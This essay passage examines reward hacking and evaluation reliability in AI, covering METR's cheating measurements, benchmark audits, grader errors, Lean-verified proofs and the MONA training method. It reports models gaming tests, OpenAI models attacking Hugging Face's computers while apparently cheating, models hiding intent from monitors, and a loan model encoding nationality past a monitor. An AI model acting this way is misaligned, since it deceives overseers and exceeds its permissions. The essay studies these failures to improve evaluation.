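Newer models have cheated often enough to make some evaluations unusable. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run with the same software. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The answer depended almost entirely on how the researchers scored the cheating:

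| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Counting the cheating attempts as failures probably understates what the model can do, because it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Leaving them out removes the data for several of the longest tasks, and the 71-hour estimate has a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores and the general trend, that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

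Flaws in the tests are part of the problem. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks and found that frontier models could exploit 323 of them, or 16%, when given only the task description. This figure measures how many tasks have a usable flaw, not how often a model will cheat in ordinary use. They propose alternating between attacking the tests and repairing them. Similar rounds of attack and defence in Go made KataGo harder to beat but never removed every weakness.

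Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, collected other results from the year for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack about 80% of its runs on an early version of one coding benchmark. The coding company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on another benchmark. The reviewing model judged that Claude had retrieved a known solution, instead of working one out, in 63% of the successful attempts. In July, OpenAI models that were apparently trying to cheat on their assigned tests attacked the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks.

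A survey like this gathers the most striking cases, so its figures don't give a typical rate. How to judge Cursor's result also depends on the objective. A programmer who finds an existing fix for a bug and copies it has done the job well, but a benchmark meant to measure problem-solving doesn't measure it when the fix is copied.

Rogero found mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. They generally did in Cursor's tests, though this trend did not hold among GPT models, and in ImpossibleBench, though it did not hold among Claude models. In another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less. The evidence that training can make models cheat more is more consistent. As OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 further in an experiment where its instructions conflicted with the grader's preferences, the model increasingly followed those preferences over its instructions.

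Some later results are better. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. This is a large improvement, but the test is the developer's own and covers one kind of misbehaviour. *CheatBench* (September 2026), which covers ten categories of task, including coding, mathematical research and office work, found that frontier models were still highly prone to cheating.

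### Forty-eight multiplications

An automated search for high scores can also find a genuine solution. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which had a similar general design to Sakana's system. Gemini language models proposed changes to a program, an evaluator ran and scored the result, and the system built on the best versions. The search did not retrain the models. One result was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications.

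Multiplying two 4×4 matrices, or grids of numbers, ordinarily takes 16 × 4 = 64 multiplications, because each of the 16 entries in the result is the sum of four products. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks, so using his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. Nobody had found a method of this general kind that used fewer multiplications for complex numbers.

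Such a method multiplies combinations of the first matrix's entries by combinations of the second's, then adds and subtracts the results. Anyone can check it by expanding the brackets. In Strassen's 2×2 method, for instance, the top right entry of the product is the sum of two of the seven multiplications:

a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂

The terms in a₁₁b₂₂ cancel, leaving the correct entry. In a 4×4 method, the product has 16 entries, and each could contain any of 16 × 16 = 256 terms, which gives 4,096 coefficients. Exactly 64 must be 1 and the rest must be 0. A computer can check them all almost instantly, without relying on Gemini or on AlphaEvolve's own scoring code.

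The check has to be exact because mathematicians have known since the late 1970s that approximate methods can need fewer multiplications. A search that accepted any answer within a small tolerance could return one of these methods. AlphaEvolve's search programs looked for solutions numerically but rounded the coefficients to whole and half numbers so that the solutions could be exact.

Even an exact check confirms only the statement it tests. In 1968, Shmuel Winograd published a method that also multiplies 4×4 matrices of ordinary or complex numbers with 48 multiplications: two for each of the 16 entries, two for each row of the first matrix and two for each column of the second. But it depends on ab being equal to ba, which is true of numbers but not of matrices, so it can't be applied to blocks as Strassen's method can. AlphaEvolve's method was new because it can be. An evaluator could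 not have learned any of this by expanding the algebra, nor whether the method is faster on a real computer, where additions and memory also take time.

Reinforcement learning has produced results of the same kind. DeepMind's AlphaTensor learned to find methods for multiplying matrices by treating the search as a game. In 2022 it found one that needs 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and anyone can check it in the same way. We therefore can't tell discoveries from exploits by whether reinforcement learning produced them, as the table shows.

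| Case | How the system found it | What an evaluator could have seen | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | reinforcement learning | a score 20% above people's | did the boat finish? |
| Sakana's kernels | search with language models | speed-ups of up to 100 times | a separate test of output and speed |
| o3's kernel runs | a model trained by reinforcement learning, tested afterwards | implausibly short times | a clock outside the model's reach |
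| AlphaEvolve's 48 | search with language models | one multiplication fewer than the record | expand the algebra |

### Clues before the answer

In these cases the false results were larger than the true one. AlphaEvolve saved one multiplication in 49, or about 2%, while Sakana's system seemed to save up to 99% of the running time. A very large gain is a good reason to look harder, but size alone doesn't reliably distinguish false results from true ones. The boat's 20% gain was quite believable, and a real breakthrough could be larger than 20%.

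How strange the solution looks is no better a guide. A list of 48 products with odd-looking coefficients gives a reader no more sense of why it works than a doctored kernel does. The boat's behaviour looked wrong to anyone who watched it, and it was, but move 37 also looked wrong to many Go players and was a good move.

Language models often write out their reasoning, which gives evaluators evidence that backgammon players lacked with TD-Gammon. Rogero cites a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of the reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. Many of these presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving, so a reader has to judge whether the argument is sound. When Zhong and colleagues asked other models to spot the cheating in ImpossibleBench, those models caught 86–89% of it on the short problems but only 42–65% on the repair tasks. In one case Claude Opus 4.1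 justified its code as necessary for "backward compatibility", and the monitoring model accepted this although the code did the opposite of what the task required. OpenAI researchers also found that penalising a model for its written reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

An evaluator usually learns more by changing something that should not affect a genuine solution. A fast kernel stays fast when somebody else times it, and a boat that races well still does so if the targets stop reappearing. A working repair should pass new tests written from the same instructions. The evaluator does not need to know in advance whether the solution is good, or understand how it works, but the new test must not share the old one's flaw.

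## Correct work that human graders marked wrong

A test that is too strict or wrong rejects good work. This mistake is easier to miss than a lenient test rewarding an exploit, because people seldom recheck an answer that has failed. Two evaluations from 2026 show how it happens and how graders caught it.

### An answer key with errors in it

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A leading expert could usually do one in a day or less. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed some parameters, so that nobody could look up or guess the answer. The team asked for numerical answers where possible, to avoid disputes over whether two formulas were equivalent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and other tools, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of under $3.

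Astra's score was lower at first because the team had marked several more of its answers wrong. The team then looked at these answers closely and consulted the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once the experts had corrected those errors, all of these answers proved right. The only rejection that stood was for a problem no model solved, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. So even if "several" means only three, the experts overturned three-quarters of the original rejections.

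The experts who reconsidered had made the mistakes themselves, and they presumably knew Astra's answers. That would be a worry if they had been judging style, but a physicist who finds a wrong step in a calculation can show it to anyone. A bigger weakness is that a review of rejected answers can't catch a wrong answer that was accepted because it matched a faulty solution. Two independent mistakes rarely give the same number, but some contributors had used AI tools on their problems, so a model and an expert could have made the same mistake.

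Mistaken rejections also make up a larger share of all rejections as models improve. If a model is right with probability a, the answer key is wrong with probability e, and a wrong answer never matches a wrong key, the share of rejections that are mistaken is

ae / (1 − a + ae)

Suppose the answer key is wrong for 6% of the problems. If a model gets 60% of the problems right, about 8% of its answers marked wrong are actually correct. If it gets 98% right, about 75% of them are. The same key can therefore be good enough for grading a weak model but unreliable for finding a strong model's errors.

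### Tests that rejected working code

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified asks models to repair real bugs and grades their fixes with tests the models can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, those that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

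| Fault | Problems | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the task doesn't require | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the task doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |

In one problem of the first kind, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the task description, so a correct repair fails before the tests run if its function has a different name. In one problem of the second kind, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

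These figures count faulty problems, not correct answers that were rejected. A faulty test can reject bad code as well as good, so the share of o3's rejected answers that should have passed could be well below 59.4%. The audit covered the problems most likely to have such faults, so the rate of faulty problems across the whole benchmark is probably lower too, though it is at least 82 in 500, or 16%.

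Even that minimum matters near the top of the scale. A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Most of the top models' remaining failures could therefore have been the fault of the tests.

Some models passed tests that should have been almost impossible to pass, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 such tasks. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. A programmer who does exactly what the task asks will fail a faulty test like this, while a model that has memorized the published answer will pass, so an evaluator should be more suspicious of a pass than of a failure on those problems.

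This happened even though three experts had reviewed every problem, specifically to remove unfair tests, before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the newer benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

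This time the audit also counted tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers judged this the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The best models were already scoring 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound one. Correcting only the mistaken rejections would therefore make the scores too high.

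### Accepting a proof before anyone has followed it

Mathematicians can use formal proof to accept strange but correct work without asking an expert whether the approach looks sensible. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking, and Lean is one of the languages people use to write such proofs.

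On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to check line by line. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

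People still hadn't worked out a complete explanation of why the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was true. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page working guide written with the help of several AI systems. Its 22 November version reduced the hypothesis to thirteen further statements and proved none of them outright. Rubinstein had meanwhile checked the Lean proof, including with a second, independently written checker, and found no errors. A journal referee who insisted on following the argument could not yet have accepted the proof.

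The backgammon players who copied TD-Gammon's split had no check as strong as Lean's proof checker. The checker tests only whether each step follows, so a proof can pass even if the system that wrote it has many bad habits.

### What people must still check

A proof checker can't tell whether the formal statement means what people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog's guide to such claims, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy

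aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

when n is 3 or more. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a properly written statement all the same.

That slip would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because its proof will pass every check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reported that for around 38 of those, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have assumed so.

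People had settled the statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had a proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* how they wrote it for Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, where specialists vetted it. The statement is that zeta is zero at a complex number s only if s has real part ½ or is one of the known exceptions −2, −4, −6 and so on. Because the statement already existed, nobody could have adjusted it to fit what Claude had proved.

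Dozens of people in the Lean and Mathlib communities then confirmed that the code compiled. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly the theorem in Mathlib, and several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

They used several checkers because a checker can have bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs and people worried a model might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen a model do this unless somebody asked it to. He wrote a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

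Checking the statement isn't always so easy. A company recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. People still have to judge what the theorem says, but not how the proof works.

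### Rewarding only what an overseer approves

Most tasks don't have a statement that people can settle in advance and a computer can check. A developer who trusts neither the score nor their own ability to spot exploits might reward only actions that an overseer judges to be good beforehand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval).

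Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the reward from that action plus all the rewards expected later:

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

An early action can therefore earn credit for making a later exploit possible. MONA drops the later rewards and adds the overseer's approval, A₁:

r₁ + A₁

The overseer estimates how much the action will help with the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer thinks each step is a good idea.

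Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which the exploit requires at least two actions. They tested it in three environments. The simplest, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 per move, and the game ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

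Suppose scoring honestly takes 6 moves, while blocking the camera and scoring twice takes 20. The honest plan earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and the exploit earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80, so ordinary training favours the exploit. Under MONA, the move that blocks the camera incurs a penalty of 0.01 and receives no approval, and the second box's reward comes too late to be credited to that move.

The other two environments used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set it never saw.

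In the third environment, the model summarised a loan application, removing the applicant's nationality, and then decided using only the summary. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training scored almost perfectly, which should have been impossible without the nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The model trained with MONA stayed at about 70%.

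These are good demonstrations that MONA removes a particular incentive. They don't measure what is lost when the overseer rejects a good plan, because none of the three environments contained such a plan. Every hidden strategy in them was one the designers didn't want.

Farquhar and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo's move 37 would be hard or impossible to learn with MONA, because people hadn't foreseen its value. In *MONA*, a blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah thought it probably worthwhile to give up plans whose value people can't foresee when systems are sufficiently superhuman, but they didn't recommend the method for the systems of 2025. The method also doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step, such as code that lists the expected answer to each test.

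In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the original experiment's perfect overseer with a more realistic one, a simple learned model. In that experiment's released data, an agent with ordinary training exploited the camera 91.5% of the time. An agent trained with MONA and the perfect overseer never did, and it performed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. In the best version with a learned overseer, the agent still never exploited the camera, but it performed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

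This is probably due more to short training than to MONA. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent that can barely push a box has little chance to cheat. But it shows why a low rate of exploits isn't enough to judge an approval policy, since an overseer who rejected everything would allow no exploits at all.

### A rollout as a form of approval

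Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways an overseer could decide which actions to approve. At the cautious end, the overseer approves an action only if it would help them finish the task in their own way. A less cautious overseer judges an action by how useful they predict it will be, even if they wouldn't have chosen it. A still less cautious overseer simulates what would follow from an action and approves it if the results are good.

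In 1983, top backgammon players slotted, but most authors called slotting and splitting equal, so experts would have answered the first two options differently. An overseer who asked "would this help me play my game?" would have given the split a lower mark, while one who asked "how good is this?" might have given both plays about the same mark. Some of the harm from a wrong rejection therefore comes from how the developer words the question.

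A rollout simulates the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues warn against basing approval on simulations, because an exploit that works in the simulation will earn approval too. When they tried this with the loan applications, using a frozen copy of the model to make the decisions, the model again learned to pass on the nationality. Rollouts persuaded players to accept the split, but MONA's designers would rather avoid this method. Their warning applies less to backgammon, where the rules determine who has won and a player can't tamper with the result. An overseer there who refused to look at rollouts would lose useful evidence for little added safety.

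### What rejection would have cost in backgammon

Suppose designers had trained a backgammon program with MONA and an overseer who shared the habits of the top players of the 1980s. Nearly every move earns no immediate reward, so the overseer's approval would have supplied almost all of the training signal, much as an expert's choices did for Neurogammon. If the overseer had always preferred the slot, and had preferred the play Joe Sylvester made with his 4-4, the program would have lost the following equity each time. A negative figure means that the program would have gained equity.

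| Rejected play | TD-Gammon's estimate | Keith's rollouts | eXtreme Gammon's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split with a 2-1 | .018 | −.0043 | −.0081 |
| Split with a 4-1 | – | .0087 | .0069 |
| Split with a 5-1 | – | .0087 | .0195 |
| 21/17(2) with Sylvester's 4-4 | nearly .1 | – | – |

Over a thousand games at a dollar a point, always preferring slotting, as the overseer did, would have lost 44 cents by Keith's figures and 61 cents by eXtreme Gammon's, the same amounts a player gained by switching from slotting to splitting. Rejecting the two valid splits would have lost 58 or 88 cents, but rejecting the split with a 2-1 would have saved 14 or 27 cents.

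In 1994, an evaluator using TD-Gammon's estimates would have concluded that rejecting the 2-1 split lost .018 points each time, or about 60 cents over the thousand games. If the later programs are right, an evaluator who rejected the split, perhaps only out of habit, would have been correct. The apparent loss from rejecting a surprising play depends on the estimate that made the play look good, so it will tend to be too high when that estimate is too high.

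Rejecting Sylvester's 4-4 just once would have cost nearly ten cents, as much as eleven or twelve refusals to split with a 4-1. The exact position will hardly ever come up again, but an overseer who undervalued the 17-point as an anchor would probably make similar mistakes elsewhere. If, to invent a frequency, that happened once in a hundred games and cost ten cents each time, the loss over a thousand games would be a dollar, more than for all three ace rolls together. The ten-cent figure comes only from TD-Gammon's own rollout.

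The case for rejecting a play also depends on how bad it could be. If it has a probability q of being a mistake that loses H points, and otherwise gains G points, rejecting it is better on average when

qH > (1 − q)G

If q is 5%, rejecting the split with a 4-1 makes sense only if the split would lose more than about .17 points if it were a mistake. For the 4-4 play, the loss would have to be more than about 1.9 points, nearly the value of a gammon. A backgammon player should therefore be willing to try the 4-4 play even with some doubt about the program.

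Rejecting puzzling plans can be the better choice when the possible harm, H, is much larger. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is told to make money and discovers that it can send ransomware. Even a small chance of that would justify giving up many good but puzzling plans. Backgammon is no guide to the size of H in such cases, since the worst result there is a lost stake.

MONA allows the agent to explain a puzzling action before the overseer marks it, although Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can make single-step exploits more likely, because an agent may learn to be persuasive instead of right. One reader of their blog post suggested marking down any leap that a person can't follow, even a correct one, so that the agent learns to take smaller steps. TD-Gammon could offer only its equities. A program that could explain itself might have given its reasons for leaving a good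 anchor with the 4-4, and the commentators on Sylvester's match could have judged those reasons without trusting the program.
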